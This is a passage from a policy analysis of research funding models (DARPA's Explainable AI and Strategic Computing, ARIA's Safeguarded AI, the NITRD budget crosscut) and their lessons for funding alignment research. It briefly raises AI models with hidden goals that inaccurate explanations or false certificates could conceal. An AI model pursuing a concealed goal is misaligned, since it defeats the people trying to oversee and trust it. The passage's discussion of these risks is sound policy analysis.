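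*ARPA and SCI* concludes from that history that good managers can exploit a technology that is nearly ready, but can seldom force one that is not, however talented they are or however much they spend. If this is right, a manager's main skill is judging when a technology is nearly ready.

Copying DARPA's model has proved difficult. In 2002 Congress created a Homeland Security version, HSARPA, which never approached DARPA's influence. William Bonvillian, a science policy scholar at MIT, largely blames the department for not giving the agency enough control over its own money and staff. ARPA-E kept more independence and has done better. A 2020 study by Goldstein and others found that the startups it funded patented more than similar companies but may have struggled to raise investment. An ARPA-E spokesperson said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* that the study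 had overlooked startups that grew out of university research the agency funded.

Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who both led DARPA, argue in *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (Issues in Science and Technology) that others can adapt DARPA's model to global problems. They have a stake in this claim, since they went on to run a health research fund along similar lines. HSARPA's experience suggests that a law can copy DARPA's name and job titles more easily than its independence.

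### DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

In 2017, DARPA began a four-year program called Explainable AI, which applied the agency's standard method to a problem close to interpretability. Its manager was David Gunning, one of the insiders who later wrote the agency's AI history. He assumed that the most accurate AI systems were also the hardest to understand, and that people would need explanations to know when to trust them. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped evaluate the results.

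The program tested explanations on people. In one experiment, Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University showed 124 participants an AI agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each move, and a fourth saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw only the game.

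In 2021, Gunning and colleagues published a retrospective on DARPA's explainable AI program, whose studies had involved about 12,700 people, most of them online and unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained themselves. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and a complicated explanation could make them do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The researchers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, since a developer and a soldier need to know different things.

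These are useful findings about people, but they do not show that the explanations were true. Users can like an explanation that has little to do with how the system works. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who were not part of the program, scrambled the internal numbers of image-recognition models. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced almost the same highlights afterward, so those methods could not have been explaining what the models had learned.

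Alignment researchers need to test both whether an explanation is accurate and whether people can understand it. An inaccurate explanation may hide a dangerous goal, and an accurate one is of little use if nobody can understand it. Explainable AI did much more to test people's understanding than to test accuracy. The program also suffered somewhat from bad timing, because Gunning planned it around image classifiers and game-playing agents, and large language models had begun to change the field by the time it ended.

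### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The British government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023 to copy the ARPA model. Its managers typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). One of the first was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working on the idea that mathematics could guarantee AI's safety. ARIA gave his program £59 million.

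Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that testing can reveal a danger but gives little assurance that none exists, because users will try things that testers did not. He wanted mathematical proof instead. For an AI system that runs a power grid, engineers would first write a model of the grid and a safety limit, such as a maximum probability of blackouts. AI would help search for a proof that the system stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. He called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The proof would be only as reliable as the model, so human experts would have to examine the model carefully.

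Dalrymple set out the program as three challenges to skeptics:

- **Tools:** skeptics said that nobody could define safety in the real world precisely enough for a proof.
- **Machine learning:** they said that training an AI system to meet such a definition would cost too much.
- **Applications:** they said that nobody would use the result when ordinary AI was available.

He also hoped that if the research took less than 15 years and the proven systems offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, countries and companies might find it in their interest to use powerful AI only in this way.

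Work began in 2024. ARIA planned 10 to 16 awards for the theory behind the tools, totaling up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK KTN's funding notice *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the program, for a single nonprofit that would do the machine learning. Up to five teams received funding to prepare bids over three and a half months.

In 2025, shortly before the bids were due, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably reject all of them. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to fund. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, according to ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

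ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on applications to physical systems such as power grids, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple's plan had assumed that companies might keep the most dangerous AI systems off the open market. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved that assumption.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program from the start, took over from Dalrymple in 2026. In her revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million to the tools and judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. Teams use AI to write important software along with proofs of its key security properties, and a separate team then attacks the software. The current call for proposals, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is for work in eight-week cycles. The program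 is due to end in 2027.

Stopping the machine learning award was probably a good decision. If companies were about to build the same abilities anyway, the £18 million would have added little. An agency that relied on fixed five-year grants would have found it much harder to change course. The drawback was that some teams had spent months on bids that ARIA never judged.

The change also took the program further from alignment. A proof that a firewall has no security flaws protects the public even if an unreliable AI wrote it, because the proof can be checked without trusting the AI. But the proof does not help anyone find out whether an AI system is pursuing the right goal. Ammann lists two questions as open: whether alignment methods will keep working as AI advances, and whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Other funders will have to pay for most of the research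 that could answer them.

### Who could judge alignment work

Peer review is difficult in alignment because independent experts are scarce. For the proposals that Goldstein and Kearney examined, ARPA-E used 553 outside reviewers, which is nearly half the estimated number of AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025. An alignment program on the ARPA model could start with three or four good managers.

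Even those few would not be easy to find. A researcher on leave from an AI company would know the latest models but might expect to return there. A university researcher would be more independent but might not know that a company had already solved a problem privately. ARPA-E assigns a substitute when a manager has a conflict of interest over a proposal, but that would not remove any bias in how the manager had designed the program.

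A manager also needs to recognize progress. The battery program could measure it by the price of a kilowatt-hour. For his theory projects, Dalrymple planned to judge it mainly by how much the researchers built on one another's work, and partly by subjective reviews. That is a sensible way to tell whether a research community is active, but researchers can build on one another's work for years while sharing the same mistake. People outside the program should therefore set at least some of the tests. For theory, a manager could pay a skeptic to look for the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

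### When the manager's theory is wrong

A program manager's projects often depend on the same idea, so they can all fail together. Peer reviewers also make mistakes, but theirs are spread over many unrelated projects.

Suppose a funder supports ten alignment projects, each with a 20% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Now suppose all ten depend on one manager's theory, which has a 40% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each project has a 50% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40%.

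The funder could instead hire five managers with different theories and give each two projects. Each manager has a 30% chance of at least one success. If the theories are independent, the chance that at least one manager succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, which recovers nearly all of the lost chance of success. But managers who trained in the same small community may share assumptions without noticing.

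Short terms are another protection, but only if the next manager is willing to disagree with the last one. Ammann already knew Safeguarded AI well, which made the handover easy, but someone new to the program might have questioned more of it. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could call off the machine learning award so late. A colleague who was not running the program suggested it.

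## Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993: a central plan

In 1983 DARPA published a single plan to advance chips, computers and AI software together and combine them in working military systems within about ten years. The program, called Strategic Computing, cost about $1 billion and never produced the "machine intelligence" DARPA had promised, although several of its parts did well. It is a good test of whether officials can schedule breakthroughs that depend on one another, as some ambitious plans for alignment research would require.

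### Five layers and a timetable

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress and together could produce intelligent machines. He drew the program as a pyramid. The pyramid in the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), had five layers. The table lists the layers from top to bottom and what a driverless army vehicle needed from each.

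| Layer | What DARPA planned to fund | What the vehicle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Military applications | A driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle-management system | Speeds of up to 60 km/h and trips of up to 50 km across country |
| AI software | Vision, speech, language and expert systems | Recognition of roads, obstacles and landmarks, and a route planner |
| Parallel machines | Computers with many processors working at once | 10 to 100 billion instructions per second |
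| Chips | Silicon and gallium arsenide circuits | Computers that fit in 15 cubic feet and use under 1 kilowatt |
| Infrastructure | Networks, research computers and chip-making services | Tools for the researchers working on the other layers |

The leading computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million instructions per second, so the vehicle needed a machine roughly 300 to 3,000 times faster. Its route planner was to be an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. A typical expert system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA thought the vehicle would need 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule applications a second. These were rough guesses. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA put the computing needed for the vehicle's vision at a trillion operations per second, at least ten times the figure in the table.

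DARPA worked out the requirements from the top down. The applications determined what the AI software had to do, the software determined how fast the computers had to be, and the computers determined what chips to make. DARPA also set target dates for each layer. Vision software was to recognize simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, cope with complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. DARPA expected to revise the plan as it learned more, but the dates depended on each layer being ready in time for the one above it.

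Kahn had wanted a looser program, closer to Licklider's style. He thought research was too unpredictable to promise particular products, and preferred to fund the lower layers of his pyramid and see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products they could picture. The final plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, concludes that the two men never reconciled these ideas.

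### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge and, the ministry hoped, translate between languages. Many members of Congress feared that Japan would overtake the United States in advanced computing. American researchers shared this fear but also saw a chance to get more funding. President Reagan was already raising defense spending, so DARPA could present its program as an answer to both Japan and the Soviet Union.

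DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over the first five years, including $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The eventual total was $1,000,417,775.68, according to DARPA accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request.

Japan did not overtake the United States. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, so Strategic Computing was a success for anyone who saw it mainly as a response to Japan. But many other American companies and programs also contributed, and some of the program's own supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong technical direction anyway. The Japanese project helped DARPA get funding, but it was not evidence that the technology in DARPA's plan was ready.

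### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the driverless vehicle. The company built an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high, with a video camera at the front. Its software found the edges of the road in each image, worked out the center and steered along it. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a fairly straight paved road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, which is about walking pace.

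Vision proved much harder than expected. The software could work one day and fail the next because the sun had moved. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road also caused errors. One road-following method assumed the ground was flat and failed on hills. Another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

DARPA had planned for the lower layers to supply faster computers and better vision software, but it started the layers in the wrong order. Martin Marietta was already building the vehicle when most of the vision researchers signed their contracts in 1985, and three groups did not sign until 1986. The company therefore used parts it could buy immediately.

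DARPA then added demonstrations, partly to show Congress and the press that the program was working. Martin Marietta made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration. Its engineers had little time to try experimental software from the universities, although DARPA had meant the vehicle to be a test bed for it.

The vehicle did improve. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, reached 20 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. This met the target for the demonstration, but the top speed was only a third of that in the 1983 plan.

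The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that it was "too much demo-driven". He said Martin Marietta was looking for techniques that would get it through the next demonstration instead of combining the new research. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones, and it canceled the project in April 1988. The army, which had never asked for the vehicle, had shown little interest in it.

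Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own test vehicle, Navlab, from an ordinary van. The researchers ran it slowly and could tolerate failures. A later version, Navlab-II, reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on the highway. It used neural networks, a technology that DARPA's planners had discounted.

### The Pilot's Associate and the navy's planner

The Pilot's Associate was meant to help fighter pilots who had too much information to absorb. It would combine five expert systems, covering the mission plan, the condition of the aircraft, outside threats, tactics and communication with the pilot. DARPA estimated that monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules, which the computer would have to apply perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. The software also had to understand speech in cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels.

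In 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, to develop the Pilot's Associate and awarded them $22 million in total. Both companies put in their own money, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. By 1987 Texas Instruments had a speech system with a 200-word vocabulary, a size DARPA had scheduled for 1989, and pilots tested it in F-16s. The project produced other useful parts, but DARPA canceled it before anyone had built the complete assistant.

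The battle-management work went better. Staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii had to track which ships were ready for duty and decide where to send them. DARPA and the navy built an expert system called FRESH to help. The developers installed it in a room near the headquarters and gave it the same data the staff received, but kept it separate from real operations. Navy officers used it and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours.

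That figure measures speed and does not show whether the navy made better decisions. FRESH was only one of five expert systems planned for the headquarters, and work on the next began nearly a year late. Still, the navy used FRESH routinely. Existing expert-system methods suited the task, the developers could start with a simple version, and the system did not need computer vision.

### Eight ways to manage one plan

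Kahn and Cooper both left DARPA in 1985. So did Lynn Conway, a chip designer Cooper had hired to turn the plan into a working process. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, thought hardest about how to combine the program's parts. He wanted one contractor in each area of AI to collect the other teams' software, make it work together and pass a complete system to the applications about every two years. Carnegie Mellon took this role for vision. But Ohlander left before finishing his plan, and Carnegie Mellon found that other laboratories' software was hard to integrate and often failed outdoors, so it decided to write what it needed itself.

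Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that one general vision system or expert system could suit every job. He merged the research and applications offices because he thought they were duplicating each other's work. He then spent much of his time defending the budget, because Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986, but only about $104 million was available for the program's planned work.

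Cutting the budget for one layer of the program also delayed the others. The budget for parallel machines fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million between January and August 1986, and some applications did not get the expected computers. The land vehicle received one of the program's new parallel machines in the summer of 1987, a few months before DARPA ended the vehicle's development.

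Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist who succeeded Amarel in late 1987, did not believe anyone could coordinate so many uncertain technologies. He compared the plan to swimming against a current and preferred to "ride the wave" by backing technologies that were already advancing. He cut support for expert systems and other AI research that had fallen behind, and favored parallel computers.

Each of these cuts was reasonable on its own. Two companies had spent years trying to build a general tool for making expert systems, and neither had managed to combine all the necessary abilities. But the applications depended on expert systems, so cutting that work meant giving up the plan's main goal. A strict central planner would have spent more on whichever part was holding up the rest. That works if the part lacks money, but nobody knew whether more money would have produced the general tool.

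Stephen Squires, who managed the research on parallel machines, got better results by giving small sums to many designs and larger sums to those that still performed well as their builders added processors. This method suited his field because speed is easy to measure. By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its attention from intelligent machines to fast scientific calculation, and the federal high-performance computing program absorbed the work. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, and Congress never asked for a review of what the program had achieved.

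### The dispute over the verdict

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never connected. DARPA commissioned their history and gave them unusual access, but it stopped funding the work before they finished and never showed them all its records. They still think DARPA probably spent the program's money as effectively as any government research program, but on a wide range of computing research instead of a coordinated attempt at machine intelligence.

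Most people regard the program as a failure, according to *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education. The reviewer, computer scientist Jonathan Bowen, found this unsurprising because success required so many unknown things to go right. He also regretted that the program largely ignored networks, which turned out to matter more. John Alic, in *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the label of failure misleading. He argues that nobody can know what DARPA would have achieved by sticking to its original plan, and that new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field.

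The program's defenders have their strongest evidence in parallel computing and speech. Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported, built the Connection Machine, whose second version had about 65,000 simple processors. By 1988 it could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations per second on large problems, which helped persuade skeptics that such machines could work. But they were hard to program, and many AI tasks did not divide neatly among thousands of processors. According to Issues in Science and Technology, about 90% of the company's machines went to federal agencies and defense contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

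The plan called for speech recognition with a vocabulary of 1,000 words by 1988. Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized that many with 95% accuracy in 1987. Roland and Shiman judge that research on speech and written language met or exceeded its goals. Speech researchers also had deadlines, but they could improve their systems without waiting for a vehicle or a new kind of expert system.

The program also trained people. DARPA had warned in 1983 of a shortage of AI researchers and chip designers. The program bought computers for university laboratories and helped pay for a service that made the chips that students designed. Martin Marietta hired many University of Maryland graduates to work on the land vehicle. This benefit is harder to measure than a speech system's accuracy, and some of these people would have entered the field without the program.

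Better scheduling might not have saved the plan. *DARPA's Impact on AI* argues that perception, knowledge and learning have to shape one another throughout an intelligent system, so engineers cannot simply build them separately and join them at the end. For example, a robot needs to know something about desks to recognize one from an odd angle. If this is right, DARPA lacked not only some of the parts but also a theory of how they should fit together.

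The two sides are partly judging different things. Strategic Computing produced enough to be defensible as an investment in computing research, but it failed as a test of central planning because its successes came mostly from work that did not have to wait for the other layers.

### The odds of finishing on time

If a system needs four new parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by the deadline, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If one part has only a 10% chance and the others still have 80%, the figure falls to about 5%. A planner who looks at the parts one by one can see three projects on schedule and miss how unlikely the whole system is to be ready on time.

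Paying two independent teams to work on each part greatly improves the odds. If each team has an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, and the chance of getting all four parts rises to about 85%. But the parts have to fit together, and teams that take different approaches tend to produce parts that don't. DARPA had this problem when it supported many lines of AI research at once. Agreeing early on how the parts will exchange information makes them easier to combine, but it can rule out an approach that nobody has thought of yet.

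If one part of a program is much less certain than the others, a funder should test it first, while stopping is still cheap. DARPA paid for the vehicle before most of the vision research had begun. Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft, whose managers could plan in detail because every part already existed or was within reach.

### Alignment goals with missing parts

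Some aims of alignment research resemble the land vehicle. Suppose a government wanted inspectors to certify, by examining a model's internal workings, that it had no hidden goal. The inspectors would need a definition of a goal precise enough to apply to a neural network, a method for finding goals that fit it, and evidence that the method rarely missed one. The method would also have to work on the largest models. Researchers have partial methods for finding particular goals, but no agreed definition and no way to show that a search was complete. Hiring and training the inspectors now would be like building the vehicle before its vision system.

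Other goals, such as testing interpretability methods on planted mechanisms, are more like FRESH. The models and basic methods exist, so a deadline can usefully force a team to finish, publish its results and let others check them.

A deadline for the certificate would be more dangerous than the deadline for the vehicle. Martin Marietta's engineers responded to their deadline by using software that worked on the test road. Inspectors under similar pressure might search only for the kinds of goals they knew how to find, and then certify the model anyway. Everyone could see when the vehicle left the road, but a false certificate might go unnoticed until the model did serious harm, and would encourage people to trust the model in the meantime.

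The best argument for deadlines is that AI companies will not wait for the theory. If they build far more capable systems within three years, a reliable certificate in ten years may come too late. But urgency makes an early discovery more valuable without making it more likely. A funder in a hurry should therefore pay now for protections that use existing methods and do not depend on the certificate.

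The funder can still set dates for research on the missing parts, as long as they are dates for deciding whether and how to continue. After 18 months, for example, skeptics could look for counterexamples to a proposed definition of a goal. If the definition held up, the funder could pay for a method based on it. Otherwise, the funder could try another approach or stop. The funder should also leave some money uncommitted, since the most important part may be missing from the plan, as neural networks were in 1983.

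## Interagency budgets: high-performance computing and NITRD

Since 1991 federal agencies have coordinated most of the government's unclassified computing research by adding up their spending in a shared table and meeting to compare their work. Each agency chooses and pays for its own projects, with no master plan or common fund. This arrangement has outlasted Strategic Computing by decades, and it offers a cheap way to give alignment research a place in the federal budget. But it also lets agencies make spending on a subject appear to grow by relabeling existing work.

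### What the 1991 Act created

By the late 1980s several agencies had their own programs on fast computers and networks. In 1989 DARPA, NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy drew up a joint plan to raise their combined spending from about $500 million a year to about $1.1 billion in the fifth year, according to *High Performance Computing and Communications* (1994), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

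Two years later Congress passed the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*. It required the President to run a national program and the director of OSTP, the White House science office, to coordinate the agencies and report to Congress every year. It also called for a faster national research network and work on "Grand Challenges", scientific problems that needed powerful computers.

The Act authorized large sums, including $213 million for NSF's part of the program in fiscal 1992, rising to $413 million in 1996. An authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money later, so each agency still had to win its money from its own appropriations subcommittee every year. The amounts for NSF and NASA were also to come "from sums otherwise authorized to be appropriated", so they were shares of totals that Congress had already authorized for those agencies.

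Congress has since expanded and revised the program. According to NITRD, a 1998 law added Internet research, a 2007 law required spending figures for each subject area, and a 2017 law officially gave the program its present name.

### How agencies fill in the table

The director of OSTP sets the program component areas, which are the subject headings for the budget crosscut. When an agency sends its budget request to OMB, it must identify the activities that belong to the program and the amount it wants for each. OMB reviews these submissions, and a small coordination office helps the agencies put their figures into a yearly supplement to the President's budget.

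If NSF plans to spend $3 million on robotic hands and a third of the work is on AI, it reports the whole $3 million under robotics. It also lists $1 million in a separate table of AI spending reported under other headings. Someone adding up all federal AI research can include the $1 million without counting it twice in the program's total.

Officials who fund similar research also meet in working groups, including groups on AI, cybersecurity and high-end computing. They can compare plans, avoid paying for the same study twice, or issue a joint call for proposals. A subcommittee with members from each agency, OSTP and OMB oversees NITRD. According to the Congressional Research Service, the subcommittee's work includes policy and budget planning.

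The coordination office has had little power over the figures. In 1994 its director worked there part-time while running the National Library of Medicine. GAO found that the office did not assess the agencies' programs or approve their budgets. Managers at each agency decided what to count without common guidelines, so one agency might include a kind of project that another left out.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2021 also required a yearly report on AI research spending, including spending on the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university-based centers led by NSF. The NITRD supplement now serves as that report too. It omits much classified work because the 1991 Act generally exempts computer systems that process classified information.

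### The fiscal 2026 figures

The latest supplement, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, reports a request of $7.8 billion in 12 component areas. AI is the largest, at $1.83 billion. Agencies also class $0.99 billion from the other areas as AI research, which brings the AI total to $2.8 billion.

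| Agency | Total request ($ million) | In the AI area | AI in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,755 | 172 | 576 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 1,579 | 340 | 54 |
| DARPA | 1,470 | 242 | none reported |
| Energy Department, except its nuclear security agency | 1,411 | 313 | 135 |
| NSF | 836 | 412 | 105 |
| NIST | 202 | 48 | 6 |
| All others | 579 | 307 | 112 |
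| Total, with rounding | 7,832 | 1,834 | 989 |

The ranking of AI funders depends on what counts as AI. NIH, which funds medical research, ranks fifth in the AI area alone, but first, with $748 million, when the AI work it reports under other headings is included. DARPA reports no AI work under other headings, although it requests $196 million for cybersecurity and $1 billion for electronics. It may classify its projects differently.

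Some of the figures look more like estimates than totals of individual projects. In its figures for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, NIH classed 40.3% of its spending in the area for large-scale data as AI each year, and 37.7% in the area for human interaction with computers. NIH seems to have multiplied each year's budget by a fixed percentage. That is understandable for a request, since the agency cannot know which proposals it will fund, but a rise in NIH's total budget would then automatically appear as a rise in AI research.

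None of the supplement's tables has a line for alignment. The closest text is a sentence about making AI systems more secure, which lists "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" among the research subjects but gives no amount. Other headings cover the physical safety of robots and the reliability of software, but a project on either might not address whether an AI system pursues the right goal. The supplement therefore shows only that the agencies planned to spend between zero and $2.8 billion on alignment.

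The fiscal 2026 supplement also came too late to help Congress decide on funding. By law, OSTP should submit the report along with the President's request. The President sent the request in May 2025, and the supplement appeared a year later, seven months into the fiscal year. It shows requested funding for NSF's computing research falling by 57% from 2025, as part of a proposed cut to the agency that Congress had already rejected. The previous edition, the council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), was also late, but it had a long section on what each working group was doing. The 2026 edition has no such section, so readers can see what agencies requested but can't tell whether they worked together.

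### What the reviews of 1994 and 1995 found

The program's reported budget grew from $654 million in fiscal 1992 to a request of $1.15 billion for 1995. *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995), a report by a National Research Council committee, concluded that much of this money was for computing work that agencies had already been funding before the program began. Agencies also moved more existing projects into the program every year. The committee could not separate the old, relabeled and new activities because each agency treated its figures differently.

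The committee sorted the program's 88 budget items by kind of work. About 30% of the 1995 request was for research on computer, software and communications technology, and roughly half was for supercomputer facilities and applications. The committee's *Review of the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative Budget* (1995) describes a "bandwagon" effect. The program was politically popular at a time of tight budgets, so agencies had a reason to put loosely related projects in it.

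The committee worried that basic computing research was vulnerable because almost all federal computing research now belonged to one initiative, and a future Congress that tired of the initiative might cut all of it. The committee recommended that NSF and DARPA keep strong computing programs outside any special initiative.

The committee still judged the program generally successful and opposed central control of it. It reasoned that nobody can predict which computing research will succeed, so agencies should be free to try different approaches. GAO, however, wanted a detailed technical agenda with priorities and ways to measure progress, especially because the Clinton administration now expected the program to produce technology for a national information network. The President's science adviser agreed that an agenda was needed but objected to central control of the budget, which GAO said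 it had never proposed.

GAO also found that the White House had not yet appointed the outside advisory committee the Act required. Officials worried about conflicts of interest, because the industry experts they needed worked for companies with a stake in the program. An alignment program would have the same difficulty.

### Short-term research and miscounted spending

The advisory committee finally began work in 1997 and reported in 1999 that federal support for computing research was too small and too focused on short-term problems. Agencies under budget pressure had favored work that served their immediate missions. A crosscut does not reveal this problem because it does not separate spending on next year's software from spending on questions that may take 15 years to answer.

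The administration proposed a new computing initiative for fiscal 2000. By September 1999, according to NITRD, the advisers were writing to Congress about pending cuts to the proposed increases. The advisers could identify the bias toward short-term work and persuade the White House to act, but funding still depended on the appropriations subcommittees.

In 2005 the same committee reviewed cybersecurity, which has some similarities to alignment today. It found that the government was neglecting long-term research on protecting civilian systems, and that American universities had fewer than 250 active specialists. It recommended another $90 million a year for NSF's cybersecurity research. It also found that agencies were coordinating this work poorly, even though NITRD and its predecessors had existed for more than a decade.

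*The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (Figliola, 2004) lists seven NITRD headings, none of them devoted to cybersecurity. Security appears only as one of several aims under the headings for large networks and for reliable software. Cybersecurity later got its own area, for which agencies reported $746 million in fiscal 2024. This is an encouraging precedent for alignment, but the total does not show how much of the work was new. Governments and companies also had an obvious reason to spend more on cybersecurity as attacks became more common.

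The most serious criticism of the figures came from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). For the report, experts reviewed the 100 largest awards that NIH had reported as computing research. These awards totaled nearly $600 million, about half of NIH's contribution to the crosscut. The experts judged that only 2% to 11% of the money, or about $12 million to $66 million, was for research on computing. The rest paid for useful computing work that supported medical research but did not advance computer science.

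PCAST concluded that the country was spending far less on computing research than the reported total of more than $4 billion, but it did not calculate the true amount. The NIH result does not necessarily apply to every agency. The Computing Research Association's *Computing R&D in the President's Budget Request* (2011) says the reviewers had some confidence in the figures from NSF and DARPA.

NIH was the example because its records were detailed enough to check. This gives agencies an incentive to publish less, since the agency that published the most detail received the most embarrassing result. The 2026 supplement lists no individual projects, so a reader could not use it to repeat the check.

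### What coordination changed

PCAST thought NITRD coordinated its members well. But the council found that the program had neither the mandate nor the staff to develop long-term strategy, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Releases Report* (2010). The effect of coordination is also hard to measure, because agencies were already paying for fast computers and networks in 1991 and would have continued without the Act.

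The Mosaic web browser shows how hard it is to assign credit. The National Research Council listed it among the program's accomplishments and called it entirely unexpected. Programmers wrote it at a supercomputer center in Illinois that NSF had helped set up in the 1980s, years before the Act. The program's money may have helped pay for the work, but neither the center nor NSF's support for it depended on agencies sharing a budget table.

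Coordination deserves more credit for projects that needed several agencies. For example, NSF, DARPA and NASA jointly reviewed proposals for digital libraries research. PCAST credits this initiative with leading to Google, whose founders were students at Stanford, one of the universities the initiative supported. NSF might have funded Stanford by itself, but the joint competition brought in money and reviewers from agencies with different interests, and a working group can plausibly make that happen.

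The joint plan may also have helped agencies get larger budgets. Reported spending closely followed the 1989 plan, and a common program with a popular purpose is easier to explain to Congress than nine separate requests. More than half of the increase the President requested for fiscal 1995 was for a newly added component on information infrastructure, according to AIP's *House Science Subcommittee Reviews HPCC FY95 Budget Request* (1994). But agencies had a reason to relabel existing work as part of the growing program, so the reported totals overstate the effect.

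For alignment research, coordination would probably help with work that involves more than one agency. NIST staff could tell NSF which tests they lack, and NSF could fund researchers to develop them. The Energy Department could offer those researchers time on its computers. A working group could arrange this without a new component area, provided each agency had some money of its own to contribute.

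### An alignment area or sub-area

OSTP could create a component area for alignment without a new law, because its director already has the power to set the areas. A separate budget line would at least show how much each agency spends on alignment research. An OMB examiner could then ask why an agency that buys many AI systems funds no research on whether those systems do what people intend.

The heading might not outlast the director who creates it, because OSTP can change the areas to fit an administration's priorities. In 2004, one of the seven areas covered the social and economic effects of computing as well as training. The nearest area in the 2026 supplement is Education and Workforce, and its description is about teaching people to use and develop technology.

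A sub-area for alignment within AI would be more modest. NITRD already has one for advanced wireless research within its communication networks area. The supplement gives that sub-area's spending by agency, with totals of $363 million in fiscal 2024, an estimated $742 million in 2025 and a request for $174 million in 2026. The total doubled in 2025 entirely because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's figure rose from $25 million to $414 million. Spending by the other agencies fell slightly. A similar table for alignment would let readers see when one large program was raising the total while spending elsewhere fell.

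The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a crosscut that began in 2000, has long reported separately on research into environmental, health and safety risks. It later put this work in an area called "responsible development". In 2008 GAO checked the 119 projects that agencies had reported as mainly about these risks in fiscal 2006, and found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were mainly about something else. Agencies had little guidance on how to report projects with more than one purpose. The auditors could find the misclassified projects because they could examine each project individually.

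A fixed share of a budget can oblige an agency to spend money on a subject, which a budget heading alone does not. James Watson, who led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, decided at the start to reserve part of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The share began at about 3% and rose to 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH's genome center. The money supported a new community of scholars who studied subjects such as genetic privacy and discrimination, though critics complained that their work had too little influence on policy.

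The genome center's 5% was a share of its own budget, but NITRD has no budget of its own. Five percent of the $2.8 billion for AI would be about $141 million, but no official could collect it from the agencies, so Congress would have to write the requirement into each agency's appropriation.

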